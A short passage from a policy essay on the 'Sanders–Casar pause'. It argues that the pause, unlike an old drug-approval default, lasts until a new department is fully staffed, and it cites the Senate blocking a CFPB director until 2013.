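The law would also have to settle what happens when officials do nothing. Under the rule that Frances Kelsey had to work around, a drug could go on sale if officials did not respond, so a president could have let every application through by leaving the office empty. The Sanders–Casar pause, by contrast, continues until the department is fully staffed. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, Senate Republicans who disliked the agency blocked the confirmation of a director until July 2013. Opponents of the pause would prolong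 it if they used the same tactic against the new department.
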